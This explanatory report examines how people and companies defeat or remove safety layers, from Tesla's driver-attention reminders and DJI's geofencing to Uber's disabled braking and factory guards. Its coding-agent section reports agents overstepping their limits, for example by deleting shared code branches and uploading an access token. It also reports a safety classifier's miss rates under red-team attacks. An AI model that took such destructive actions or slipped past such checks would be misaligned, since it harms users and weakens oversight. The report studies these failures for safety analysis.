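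Combining the first and fourth rows of the table suggests a larger change than the 26% increase. Initial reminders that began with both hands off the wheel rose from about 52 per 1,000 miles in the first week to about 189 in the fourth, while those that began with a hand on the wheel fell from about 210 to 142. These figures are rough because the video did not always show the hands, but they indicate that most reminders went to drivers who were already touching the wheel in the first week and to drivers who had let go in the fourth.

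In these cases the driver did nudge the wheel, so the torque sensor received a genuine signal, unlike with a weight on the wheel. The mistake was inferring from the nudge that the driver was attentive. This is more like a guardrail misclassifying a request than like a falsified sensor.

It is harder to tell whether the drivers became less safe. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) notes that the odds of a crash rise with the length of a lapse in attention, so a system that shortens lapses could make driving safer. But if short lapses become frequent enough, the moments of attention between them may have little value. Mueller and colleagues did not measure distraction over whole trips, and their drivers were getting used to a new car as well as a new system.

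The threat of a lockout may have worked better than the reminders. Lockouts fell from nine in the first week to one in the fourth, and the authors conclude that lockouts deter prolonged misuse. The evidence is thin, because one driver had 12 of the 16 lockouts and three others had the rest. Three of these four drivers tried to turn Autopilot back on after a lockout, so the slowdown alone had not deterred them from using it.

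IIHS also describes a study of 29 volunteers who each drove a 2017 Volvo S90 with Pilot Assist for four weeks. Volvo updated the software twice during the three years of data collection, so the researchers compared three groups. All three ate, groomed themselves or used electronics more often with Pilot Assist on than without it. The first two groups became more distracted in the second half of the month. The third group, which had the updated reminders, did not, but its drivers were distracted more than 30% of the time throughout. The researchers could not attribute the differences to the updates, partly because they had begun to recruit people who drove more on highways.

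Earlier IIHS research, described in *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation*, similarly found that after a month with Pilot Assist, drivers were more than 12 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel as when they drove manually. That comparison does not isolate the effect of the reminder system, since a car that keeps itself in its lane also gives drivers less reason to hold the wheel.

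### How the safeguards rate

In March 2024 IIHS published its first ratings of the safeguards in 14 partial automation systems from nine makers. It rated one acceptable (Teammate, on the Lexus LS), two marginal and 11 poor.

The engineers blocked the camera, hid the driver's face, had the driver look down, and had the driver take both hands off the wheel. For hands-free systems, they also had the driver hold a foam block the size of a phone. A system passed if it did not start under these conditions, or issued an alert if it was already on. None of the 14 systems passed every test. Ford's systems reacted immediately to a covered lens or face but did not detect that the driver's hands were busy. BMW's system detected when the driver's hands were off the wheel but did not react to a covered lens or face. The Mercedes-Benz had no driver-monitoring camera.

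IIHS also set time limits. Within 10 seconds of detecting a distracted driver, a system should give an alert in two forms, such as sound and a visual warning. Before 20 seconds it should add a third form or begin to slow the car, and by 35 seconds it should be slowing the car in any case. The system should then call for help and stay off for the rest of the drive. Lexus Teammate gave its first alerts after four seconds and began slowing the car after 16. Seven systems failed to give an alert in two forms within 15 seconds, and only GM's met all the emergency requirements.

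Shorter limits leave drivers less time to exploit between reminders, so they address the behaviour that Mueller and colleagues observed. The tests measure whether a system detects that a face is missing, but a system could pass and still mistake a figurine's face for the driver's.

Makers may also have changed their software since IIHS rated it. IIHS tested Tesla's two systems with software from before the December 2023 recall. It announced no new safeguard ratings between May and October 2026, although Kelley Blue Book reports that it plans to add driver attention to the criteria for its safety awards.

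### When the maker relaxes the monitoring

A carmaker can weaken the attention monitor with a software update, without drivers tampering with their cars. In July 2023 NHTSA ordered Tesla to explain an update that let some drivers use Autopilot for extended periods without a prompt to touch the wheel. Krisher reports that the agency wanted to know how many cars had received the update, how Tesla chose them and whether any had crashed. NHTSA feared that drivers would supervise Autopilot less carefully, and that more of them would try to activate the setting now that it was public.

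Fisher suggested that Tesla might have switched on the cabin cameras to compensate, replacing one check with another that Fisher considers better. If Tesla had not switched them on, it had reduced the only check on those drivers.

Electrek's *Tesla cracks down on FSD hacking devices, remotely shuts down access* says this setting became known as "Elon Mode". The article also alleges that a prominent promoter of Full Self-Driving used a device to suppress the reminders in videos that Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, regularly shared. Electrek inferred this from the absence of reminders in the videos, and the promoter did not answer questions about it. If the allegation is correct, Tesla benefited from publicity that depended on bypassing its own monitor.

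### Devices that unlock Full Self-Driving

In 2026 Tesla acted against a different kind of device, which switches on Full Self-Driving in countries that have not approved it. Tesla fits its cars with the necessary hardware worldwide and locks the feature by region. According to Carscoops, the devices cost about €500 and send false signals over the car's internal network so that the software behaves as if the car were in an approved country.

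The region lock only limits where the system may run, and the reports do not suggest that the devices also switch off the attention monitor. The danger is that the car uses a driving policy on roads where no regulator has approved it. Many of the owners had already paid for the feature, including some in South Korea who had spent over $6,000 on it for Chinese-built cars that did not qualify.

By early April, Tesla was detecting the devices remotely and disabling Full Self-Driving on the cars that had them. Teslarati's *Tesla hits FSD hackers with surprise move* reports cases in Europe, China, Japan, South Korea and the UK, and says owners who had bought the feature got no refunds. Electrek reports that owners in China received notices of permanent bans and that their cars went back to standard Autopilot. Tesla can do this because its cars stay connected and record unusual behaviour, but a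 figurine in front of the camera leaves no unauthorised device on the network for it to find.

Sources disagree about what the figure of 100,000 refers to. Teslarati writes that over 100,000 owners in China had reportedly fitted the devices. ThreatCluster's *Tesla Disables Unauthorized FSD Access in Over 100,000 Vehicles*, which summarises an article by the car site Autoevolution, gives 100,000 as the number of cars that Tesla disabled worldwide. The second version may be a garbled form of the first. GearCrushers mentions both the disabling and the 100,000 cars in a headline, but its text gives the number as installations in China. None of these outlets says who did the counting, so neither version is reliable.

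The figure for South Korea is smaller. OECD's *Illegal Activation of Tesla FSD AI System in South Korea* (2026) records 85 reported cases, which the authorities referred to the police. Unauthorised modification can bring up to two years in prison in South Korea, but privacy rules hamper enforcement. The count includes only cases that came to official attention.

Tesla may since have lifted some of the bans. BASENOR's *Tesla Reactivating FSD for Users Banned Over CAN Bus Hacks* (2026) says some banned owners regained access in late August. BASENOR sells Tesla accessories, and its report relies on a single social media post. Tesla had made no statement, and it was unclear how many owners were affected or whether the company had restored their access on purpose.

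## How do users of software agents treat permission checks?

The user of a coding agent, a software agent that writes and runs programs, has a job like that of the driver in a partially automated car, but decides before each action instead of after a mistake. The agent's learned controller is a language model that works in a loop. The user describes a task, and the model proposes a step, such as reading a file or running a command. Ordinary software carries out the step and returns the result to the model, which then proposes the next step.

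Many of these steps are shell commands, typed instructions that the computer usually carries out with the user's own access rights. Shell commands made up more than 45% of the agents' steps in *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), a collection of almost 18,000 real sessions. A shell command can list the files in a folder, but it can also delete them, send a password to another computer or change a company's live database. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes incidents from the company's log. In one, an agent misread an instruction and deleted shared branches of code. In another, an agent uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computer cluster. These agents had gone further than the user wanted without anyone attacking them.

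The simplest guardrail is a permission prompt, which pauses the agent until the user approves or rejects an action. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally showed one before every file change and shell command, according to *Auto mode for Claude Code*. The user makes the judgement that a classifier makes in other guardrails, and can therefore bypass the check by approving without reading or disable it by turning the prompts off.

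### Approving, pre-approving and switching off

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts but reject 39% of its plans, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic takes the contrast as a sign that many people click through the prompts by reflex, a habit known as approval fatigue. The approval rate alone does not prove this, because most commands are harmless and a careful reviewer would also approve nearly all of them. Users may also reject a plan because they prefer another approach.

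Claude Code also has a mode that skips the prompts. Anthropic calls this bypassing permissions, although it disables the check. A quarter of interactive sessions start in this mode, and 62% of users have at some time either used it or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. The 62% is harder to interpret because it combines people who turned off all checks with people who may have waived them for one routine command.

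Users can also write rules that approve certain commands in advance. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written one for shell commands. Anthropic reports that 5% allow every shell command and another 43% allow any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly as permissive. It does not specify whether these are percentages of all active users or only of those who have written rules, so the share of active users with such a broad rule could be either almost half or about a quarter.

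Experienced users are less likely to approve actions one at a time. In an earlier Anthropic study, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for users with around 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn is the agent's work in response to one message.) The study attributes the change to gradually growing trust, but notes that part of it may just be users changing the default setting, which was manual approval. People who continue for 750 sessions may also have been more trusting from the start.

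Experienced users may therefore be replacing approval with supervision, watching the agent and stopping it when something looks wrong. This gives weaker protection against sudden harm, because a command can finish before the user reacts. The median Claude Code turn in Baumann and colleagues' data lasted about 20 seconds. Users interrupted 4.5% of turns and objected to the result after about 46%, but many of these interruptions and objections were probably about the quality of the work. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers, of whom 65% said they stepped in because the agent had misunderstood the task and only 34% because it was about to run a risky or destructive command.

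### An experiment with one dangerous command

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to measure how well people review permission prompts. The testers worked with the agent in a test environment. They knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving the prompt never ran anything dangerous.

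The testers rejected the command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. Anthropic also gave the same commands to the classifier behind auto mode, its automated alternative to the prompts, which blocked 937, or 89%. The classifier blocked 800 commands that testers had approved, and testers rejected 6 that the classifier allowed. The remaining numbers follow from these:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
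|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Both the classifier and the tester missed 110 dangerous commands. Requiring approval from both for every command would have stopped 943, or 89.6%, about 0.6 percentage points more than the classifier alone. The testers caught 5% of the commands that the classifier missed, compared with 15% of those it blocked. This suggests that the two tend to miss the same commands, which limits how much human review can add.

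Testers also rejected dangerous commands less often as prompts accumulated, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same. This is the most direct evidence of approval fatigue, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the decline is a difference between people who saw it early and others who saw it late. Anthropic does not say whether the vendor chose the moment at random.

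Anthropic was studying its own product and published the results when it made auto mode the default. The testers had no code or data of their own at stake, which probably made them less careful than a developer working on a company's live system. They also knew less about which commands belonged in the project. Anthropic does not report how many harmless commands the testers and the classifier rejected, which matters because a reviewer who rejects everything would catch every dangerous command. The gap between 13.6% and 89% is so large that these weaknesses probably don't explain all of it, but the 13.6% may not apply to developers in general.

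If it did, manual approval would protect very little. A quarter of sessions start with the check off, so even if every command in the other sessions triggered a prompt, users would stop only about 10% of dangerous commands (0.75 × 0.136), assuming dangerous commands are equally common in both kinds of session. The classifier, running in the same three-quarters of sessions, would stop about 67%. Users who disable the classifier also lose more protection, since it has an 89% chance of stopping a dangerous command, compared with 13.6% for manual prompts.

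### How the classifier decides

Auto mode allows the agent's actions that only read or search, and anything the user's narrower rules permit. It also allows edits to files inside the project folder, because the user can review and reverse them later. Everything else goes to the classifier, including shell commands, web requests and changes to files outside that folder.

The classifier is a language model that works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, the second stage reasons through the same information before deciding. On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic employees' agents, the first stage alone would have blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, while the full process blocked 0.4%. But on a separate test set of dangerous actions, the full process missed 17%, compared with 6.6% for the first stage alone.

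The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or the output of earlier steps. The agent therefore cannot argue that an action is safe, and hostile instructions in a web page cannot reach the classifier directly. However, the classifier may be unable to tell where a detail came from. For example, if the agent proposes to cancel a job by its number, the classifier cannot check whether the agent looked up the number or invented it.

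A user's own rules could defeat this design. If a rule approved every Python program in advance, the agent could run almost anything without the classifier checking it. Auto mode therefore suspends rules broad enough to permit arbitrary code until the user switches to another mode. It keeps narrow rules, such as permission to run a code formatter. Anthropic admits that its list of rules to suspend will always be incomplete.

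When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval, or stops if no user is present. Users therefore review the most troublesome sessions, even though they did worse than the classifier in the experiment. They may read more carefully, however, if they know that the classifier has repeatedly blocked the agent.

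Anthropic made auto mode the default on several plans from August 14, 2026. By November it was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that the agent works nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default. But users can still leave auto mode, and the usage figures above predate the change, so they do not show whether fewer people now work without checks.

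### How often the classifier is wrong

The 17% miss rate comes from 52 real actions in which an agent went beyond what an Anthropic employee wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as approved by the user. For instance, a request to "clean up" a proposed code change does not authorise the agent to overwrite the shared history. Anthropic concludes that auto mode is better than having no checks but may be worse than carefully reviewing every action.

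Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested the classifier by inserting artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic then strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the project. When Apollo tested it again, the miss rate had fallen from 12% to 7%. The second round included attacks that Anthropic had not seen, so the classifier had not simply learned the examples. Apollo designed the attacks to find weaknesses, so the 7% does not estimate the miss rate in ordinary use.

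Anthropic also compared harm in real sessions from May and June 2026 under manual approval and auto mode. It used a language model to grade sessions that its safety systems had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to share data. Among the manually approved sessions, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting records from a live database. Among the auto mode sessions, 2.4% did.

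These percentages apply only to flagged sessions, so they do not show how common harm is in each mode. If the safety systems flagged auto mode sessions three times as often as manual ones, there would be 72 harmful auto mode sessions for every 63 manual ones, and the comparison would reverse. Users also chose their own mode and may have used manual approval for riskier work.

Two independent studies found much higher miss rates on a harder kind of task. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave Claude Code 128 requests that stated a clear goal but deliberately left its limits unclear. Auto mode allowed 81% of the actions that went too far, partly because its classifier never checks edits inside the project folder, which made up 37% of all actions that changed something. When the expected command was unavailable, agents often got the same result by editing files. The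 classifier also missed 70% of the actions that went too far among those it did check.

Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, tested three agents with automated checks on the same requests. Claude Code's check approved 13 of 24 actions that the benchmark counted as violations, Qwen Code's approved 28 of 35, and OpenAI Codex's approved 78 of 84. In most cases, the information available to the check did not reveal the limit. A typical request was to delete old experiment files. The benchmark counted deleting a colleague's files as a violation, although the request did not mention ownership.

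When Yang and colleagues added the missing limits to the requests and resubmitted the same actions, the checks' miss rates fell from 67–92% to 8–26%, and the checks blocked fewer legitimate actions. When the researchers reran the tasks from the beginning with the limits stated, no agent proposed an action that exceeded them. Clearer instructions therefore improved both the agents and the checks. However, the researchers took the limits from the benchmark's answer key, and real users would have to write their own.

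These results also qualify the finding that human review adds almost nothing. Anthropic's experiment used clearly dangerous commands. If the danger depends on whose files the user meant, the user has information that the classifier lacks and could catch mistakes that the classifier cannot. But the user can do so only by reading the prompt, and only if it shows whose files the command would delete.

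### Evidence from other agents and users

Surveys cover more products than Anthropic's data but depend on self-reports. For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues asked 107 software practitioners how they handle permission requests. About 48% said they read them carefully, 34% skimmed them and 21% approved by default, with some giving more than one answer. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

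In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 64% of developers often approved at least one of seven types of action, such as running destructive commands or reading sensitive files, without close review. Developers who carefully reviewed the agent's code were almost as likely to do this (61%) as those who did not (67%). Among developers who knew of security or privacy problems with agents, 70% did this, compared with 43% of those who did not, and the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how much people used agents. These figures suggest that informing people about the risks is not enough to make them read the prompts, though they do not measure mistakes, since quick approval may be sensible for a familiar, low-risk action.

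Users review actions poorly partly because permission prompts give them little information. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) reviewed the approval designs of many agents and found that most prompts show only the raw command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) points out that a short command can start a script whose contents the user never sees. It examined 290 reports of problems with agents and found that user review played a part in 105. Users had approved actions automatically in 80 of the reports, and uninformative prompts contributed to 31. The reports do not show how often automatic approval causes harm, because people rarely report sessions in which nothing went wrong.

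People can block more unwanted actions when prompts are fewer and clearer. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise a scripted assistant through a simulated day. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond the user's request. People who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of these, over four times the rate in Anthropic's experiment. The prompts were in plain language, and unwanted actions were common enough to keep people alert. People may also have wanted some of the actions they approved, since 88% of this group let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight.

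Reducing the number of prompts did not by itself make people stricter. In a second group, a model approved eight harmless actions and left the other ten to the users, who blocked 53.9% of the unwanted actions. A third group set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. They blocked about 40%, because they mostly chose to have the assistant ask each time and then approved two-thirds of the unwanted actions it asked about. Yan recruited some of this group later, without random assignment, so the comparison with the other two is less reliable.

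One developer's choice to skip checks can also affect others, because projects often include settings files for coding agents. In *Scanning the Harness*, Kapner, Soceanu and colleagues (2026) scanned 2,660 public projects with such files and found 67 (2.5%) whose settings approved broad classes of commands in advance. Among the 533 projects that included the relevant kind of file, the share was 12.6%. This is well below the share of Claude Code users with broad rules, but the scan covered only shared files, not private settings. The scan also did not test whether the approvals take effect on someone else's computer, which depends on the agent and its other rules.

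## When have operators and makers removed safety layers themselves?

A company that builds or deploys a system can remove its safety layer for every user at once. In the best-documented case, Uber had switched off the factory-fitted automatic braking on a self-driving test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018. The drone maker DJI stopped enforcing its no-fly zones in the United States in 2025, and a former employee of the robot maker Figure AI alleges in court that the company abandoned its safety plan. These cases became public through a death, an announcement and a lawsuit, so they are little evidence of how often companies remove safety layers without anyone noticing.

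### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of March 18, 2018, a Volvo XC90 driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across the road. Uber had fitted the car with its own experimental driving system, and a test driver sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board investigated the crash and gives the full account in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The investigators say that developing such systems relies on machine learning, so the case concerns a learned controller, at least in part.

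Uber's system detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact, but it kept changing its classification of her between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object. Each time, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not predict that she would cross the car's path. Its designers had also not accounted for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. The system identified the danger only 1.2 seconds before impact.

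The car had left the factory with a safety layer for such situations, Volvo's City Safety, which warns the driver of a collision ahead and brakes automatically if the driver does not respond. It worked normally when a person drove the test car. But Uber, the operator, had set up the car with Volvo's help so that City Safety switched off whenever Uber's experimental system was driving.

The two companies gave the same technical reasons. Volvo's and Uber's radars used the same frequencies, so each was likely to misread the other's signals. The car's brake unit also had no way to prioritize one command over the other if both systems told it to brake, whereas a runtime assurance design sets that priority in advance.

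### The one-second delay

Uber had also restricted its system's emergency braking. If avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s², or increasing the braking faster than 5 m/s³, the system waited one second before acting. During that second it checked whether the hazard was real and looked for another path, and the test driver had a chance to take over. The system did not alert the driver when the delay began. If hard braking could still prevent the collision after the delay, the car braked. Otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed down gradually, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard only to soften an impact.

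Uber told investigators that it added the delay because it was concerned that false alarms could make the car brake or swerve violently for no reason. Such braking can be dangerous too. Uber's test cars had been in 37 other crashes and incidents while driving themselves, and in 25 of them another vehicle hit the test car from behind. The NTSB does not say how many of these followed unnecessary braking.

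In Tempe the delay used up almost all the time left before impact. The recorded speeds imply that the car was about 22 m from the woman when the delay began. It needed about 27 m to stop from 43 mph at 7 m/s², so a collision was already unavoidable under Uber's limits. If the car had started braking at once within those limits, it would have hit her at roughly 30 to 35 mph instead of 39. With Uber's later limit of 20 m/s³ on how quickly braking could build up, the impact speed would have been about 22 mph. The original limit on this build-up therefore mattered at least as much as the delay.

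### Would Volvo's system have prevented the crash?

Volvo simulated the crash with City Safety switched on, in 20 versions that varied the woman's walking speed and the angle at which she crossed. The system would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before the impact and started braking 1.4 seconds before it. With no reaction from the driver, the car slowed down enough for the woman to walk clear in 17 of the 20 versions. In the other three, it hit her at less than 10 mph.

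The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, and Volvo had an interest in a good result. City Safety was designed to handle pedestrians when the car was travelling at up to 43 mph, and the car was travelling at 43 to 45 mph in the seconds when the system would have had to detect her. However, independent tests gave similar results. Thatcham Research, a British organisation, recreated the crash on a closed course with a standard 2017 XC90 and a moving dummy that pushed a bicycle. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed down considerably before hitting it.

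The NTSB concluded that switching off Volvo's systems without fully replacing them "removed a layer of safety redundancy" and made the tests riskier. It named the test driver's distraction as the probable cause. She had been streaming a television show on her phone and looked down towards it for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads. An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react. The investigators also blamed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision, which they traced to an inadequate safety culture.

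Uber had removed other safeguards, which made the driver more important. Until the autumn of 2017, each test car carried two people, one to watch the road and one to record unusual events on a laptop. Uber then gave both jobs to one person. It said that a new tablet had made recording easier and that the change allowed it to run more cars. A camera filmed the driver, but supervisors rarely checked the video, and usually only after someone had reported a possible violation. Video checks had nevertheless caught 18 drivers breaking the phone policy in less than a year.

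Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash and resumed nine months later with several changes:

| | At the time of the crash | From December 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Volvo's warning and automatic braking | Off while Uber's system drove | On |
| Uber's emergency braking | One-second delay, then hard braking only if it could prevent a collision | Immediate, even if it can only soften the impact |
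| Limit on how quickly braking builds up | 5 m/s³ | 20 m/s³ |
| People in the car | One | Two |
| Camera facing the driver | Supervisors rarely checked the video | A chime and a report to the supervisor if the driver looks away for several seconds |
| Top speed in tests | 45 mph | 25 mph |

Uber resolved the conflicts between Volvo's systems and its own by moving its radars to a different frequency and agreeing with Volvo on when each braking command takes priority. Uber also reported no increase in false alarms after it dropped the delay, though that result applies only to driving at up to 25 mph on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh.

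### The lawsuit against Figure AI

Figure AI builds humanoid robots that run on learned policies. Its former head of product safety, Robert Gruendel, sued the company in federal court in California on November 21, 2025. According to Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025), Gruendel alleges that the company rejected several proposals to reduce risks because it wanted to bring a robot to market quickly, and fired him days after he raised concerns with executives.

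According to Choi, who summarises reports by CNBC and other outlets, Gruendel also alleges that one of the robots could exert enough force to fracture a human skull, and that a malfunctioning robot cut a gouge about 0.6 cm deep into a steel refrigerator door. He says the company abandoned a documented safety plan immediately after closing an investment round, which he believes could amount to fraud. Figure AI says that it dismissed him for poor performance and that his allegations are false.

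These accounts date from early in the case, before any court had tested the claims. It is unclear whether a judge has since ruled or the parties have settled. Even if Gruendel is right, the company may not have removed a safety layer. A safety plan can also cover mechanical design and testing, and a company that abandons its plan may be dropping protections it never built.

### DJI's no-fly zones

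DJI, the world's largest drone maker, openly removed the geofencing that limited where people could fly its drones. The case involves an ordinary machine with a human pilot, not specifically a learned controller, but it includes an unusually detailed explanation of why a maker removed a safety layer that worked.

Fortune (2015) reported that DJI's drones compared their GPS position with a map of restricted areas and would not fly into those areas. Users with a verified account could unlock some locations themselves but had to apply to DJI for others. The company dates the system to 2013, while Popular Science's *New DJI drone policy could fuel even more conspiracy theories* traces the no-fly zones to the backlash after someone crashed a DJI drone on the White House lawn in 2015.

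On January 13, 2025, the drone maker DJI turned its restricted zones in the United States into "Enhanced Warning Zones". The app now shows an alert, and the pilot decides whether to continue. This counts as removal because the alert does not enforce the limits. DJI had begun the same change in the UK and several EU countries a year earlier (DJI, 2025).

In a reply to critics, DJI wrote that geofencing had always been a tool for education, not enforcement. That is hard to reconcile with its 2015 statement that a drone "will, by default, not fly into or take off in" sensitive locations.

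The company's practical reasons are more convincing. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can approve flights near airports automatically and at once, but pilots then had to wait for DJI to unlock the drone. Adam Welsh, DJI's head of global policy, told Hollister in *DJI explains why it won’t stop drones from flying* that about half of US urban areas are in controlled airspace. A roof inspector with an approved time slot could therefore lose that job while waiting. DJI's airport zones also followed an international standard that did not always match the FAA's map.

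Emergency services had the same problem and less time. A government help page, *Public Safety DJI Geo-fencing Unlock Assistance*, offered them a sample letter to send with their unlock requests. DJI knew of no death or injury that resulted from a delay, but its public safety director thought it reasonable to infer that delays had reduced some victims' chances.

A person at DJI had to look at every request, and Welsh said the burden on staff had been "growing exponentially". He denied that saving money was a focus of the decision.

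Welsh's main argument was that pilots are responsible for where they fly. No regulator had made geofencing compulsory, and light aircraft don't stop their pilots from entering restricted airspace. DJI considered keeping the enforced limits at the most sensitive sites but decided against it because that would still have taken responsibility away from the pilot. Delays to roof inspections are unlikely to explain that decision, so the principle seems to have been an important reason for it.

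### What critics said, and what followed

Brendan Schulman, who used to run DJI's policy department, was one of the critics. C-UAS Hub quotes him as saying there was substantial evidence that geofencing had contributed significantly to aviation safety, and that DJI was replacing it with warnings "that the user can choose to ignore". Welsh argued that geofencing "was never going to stop a bad actor", but also described it as a way to keep newcomers out of certain areas. A safety layer may therefore prevent many careless flights even if a determined person can bypass it.

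Earlier research supports Schulman on the value of enforcement. In an Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University study, described in AVweb's *ERAU Study Finds Drone Collision Risks Near Airports*, geofencing did little to deter unauthorised flights unless it strictly restricted what the drone could do. DJI has dropped that type of geofencing but kept the warnings.

The timing also drew criticism. Engadget's *DJI will no longer block US users from flying drones* notes that a drone had hit a firefighting plane near Los Angeles days before the change. Over the fires, DJI had set up only a zone that pilots could unlock themselves, so the collision shows a weakness of the old system rather than an effect of removing it.

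DJI expects the authorities to rely more on Remote ID, a signal that identifies a drone in flight much as a number plate identifies a car. The signal helps them find a pilot who has broken the rules, whereas geofencing prevented the flight. Commercial UAV News doubts that Remote ID makes enforcement much easier, because some versions have technical limits and many older drones probably do not comply. US rules also exempt most drones under 250 grams.

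The *A50 Final Report* from ASSURE, the FAA's drone research centre, analysed Remote ID signals near US airports and found flights above the 400-foot limit and close to airfields. It warns that the end of DJI's geofencing raises further concerns about protected airspace. The magazine Flying reports that the researchers also found unauthorised flights, and that Remote ID had short range and low adoption. The study does not compare flights before and after January 2025, so it cannot show that the change caused more violations. DJI has said there was "no evidence of increased risk" in the EU, but it published no figures with that claim.

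News reports since then do not settle the question either. *Drone seizures and arrests for flying too close to World Cup events* (Skores, 2026) describes a man who faced charges after allegedly flying a drone too close to an event in Houston while trying to film a church. An enforced zone might have prevented such a flight, but the report does not link it to DJI's decision.

In October 2026, DJI warned of an unauthorised copy of its app that lets drones take off in restricted zones and turns off Remote ID (Seyfferth, 2026, *DJI warnt vor einer Raubkopie seiner Drohnen-App, die Flugverbote aushebelt*). The warning suggests that some zones were still enforced, and that users can also disable Remote ID, which was meant to replace geofencing.

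### Conflicts, costs and responsibility

Uber and DJI each removed a safety layer that conflicted with another authority over the same machine. In Uber's Volvo, two systems could command the brakes. Drone flights needed approval from both DJI and the FAA, which sometimes used different maps. Both companies could have resolved the conflict and kept the layer. Uber made the two braking systems work together after the crash. The Embry-Riddle researchers had recommended linking geofencing to the FAA's approvals, which could have spared authorised pilots the second application, and DJI was planning upgrades in that direction at the time.

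Unwanted interventions played a part in both decisions, but they had different causes. Uber feared that its system would brake for hazards that did not exist, which more accurate perception would have helped prevent. DJI's drones usually determined their location correctly but had no information that the pilot had permission to fly there, so DJI needed better access to the FAA's records.

Cost is harder to assess because companies rarely give it as their reason. Uber said that using one person per car let it test more cars, and DJI no longer has to review as many requests. Gruendel made the most direct accusation of this kind, that Figure AI put speed ahead of safety, but it has been tested the least.

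Uber and DJI also expected a person to do the work of the missing layer, and Tesla took a similar position on a layer it had not built. After a fatal crash in 2016, the NTSB recommended that carmakers prevent drivers from using partial automation on roads it was not designed for. Five makers described steps they were taking. Tesla replied that such limits did not apply to Autopilot because the driver decides where to use it, NTSB chairman Sumwalt (2019) told the US Senate in *Highly Automated Vehicles*.

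Making a person responsible does not ensure that they can act. A drone pilot who approaches an airport gets a warning and can turn back, but Uber's test driver got an alert 0.2 seconds before the impact, too late to react.

Neither Uber nor DJI needed a regulator's permission to remove these layers. The United States had no safety standard for automatic emergency braking in 2018, and Arizona did not require companies to apply before testing automated cars. Geofencing was also voluntary, and Welsh described the regulators' attitude to it as "You chose to do it. Therefore, you can choose to remove it."

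## Why do people defeat safety systems, and do less intrusive ones stay on?

Uber delayed its car's emergency braking because it feared false alarms, and DJI's geofencing held up pilots who already had permission to fly. In both cases the safety layer got in the way of ordinary work. The best evidence on this motive comes from factories, where German accident insurers have studied it for two decades. Most of the machines are lathes, presses and similar equipment with no AI, so the findings apply to learned controllers only where people have similar reasons to get rid of the safety layer.

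### Two surveys of German factories

A safeguard on a factory machine is usually a barrier or a sensor. A fixed guard is a fence or a cover. A movable guard is typically a door with a switch that stops the machine when someone opens it. A light barrier stops the machine when someone reaches through a beam. The insurers use "defeating" to mean bypassing, disabling or removing a safeguard.

Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues (2006) write in *Bypassing of protective devices on machinery* that they began their first study because nobody had reliable figures on how often protective devices were defeated. The project collected 940 short questionnaires from safety experts. On average, the experts estimated that workers in metalworking companies had permanently defeated 14% of protective devices and temporarily defeated another 23%, for a total of 37% (Lüken, Paridon and Windemuth, 2006, *Bypassing and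 Defeating Protective Devices of Machines*).

Inspectors described 202 actual cases of tampering and questioned the operators. Some machines had modes that operators could use only by tampering with a safeguard. Operators rated the resulting danger much lower than the inspectors did, and in many cases they faced no consequences for tampering.

The second survey ran from 2020 to 2022 and had 839 respondents, most of them safety professionals. *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards*, published by DGUV, the insurers' umbrella organisation, puts the share of machines with defeated safeguards at 27.2%. On 17.2% of machines, workers defeated a safeguard for a particular task and then restored it. On the other 10%, they left it defeated, which also endangers people who do not know the safeguard is defeated.

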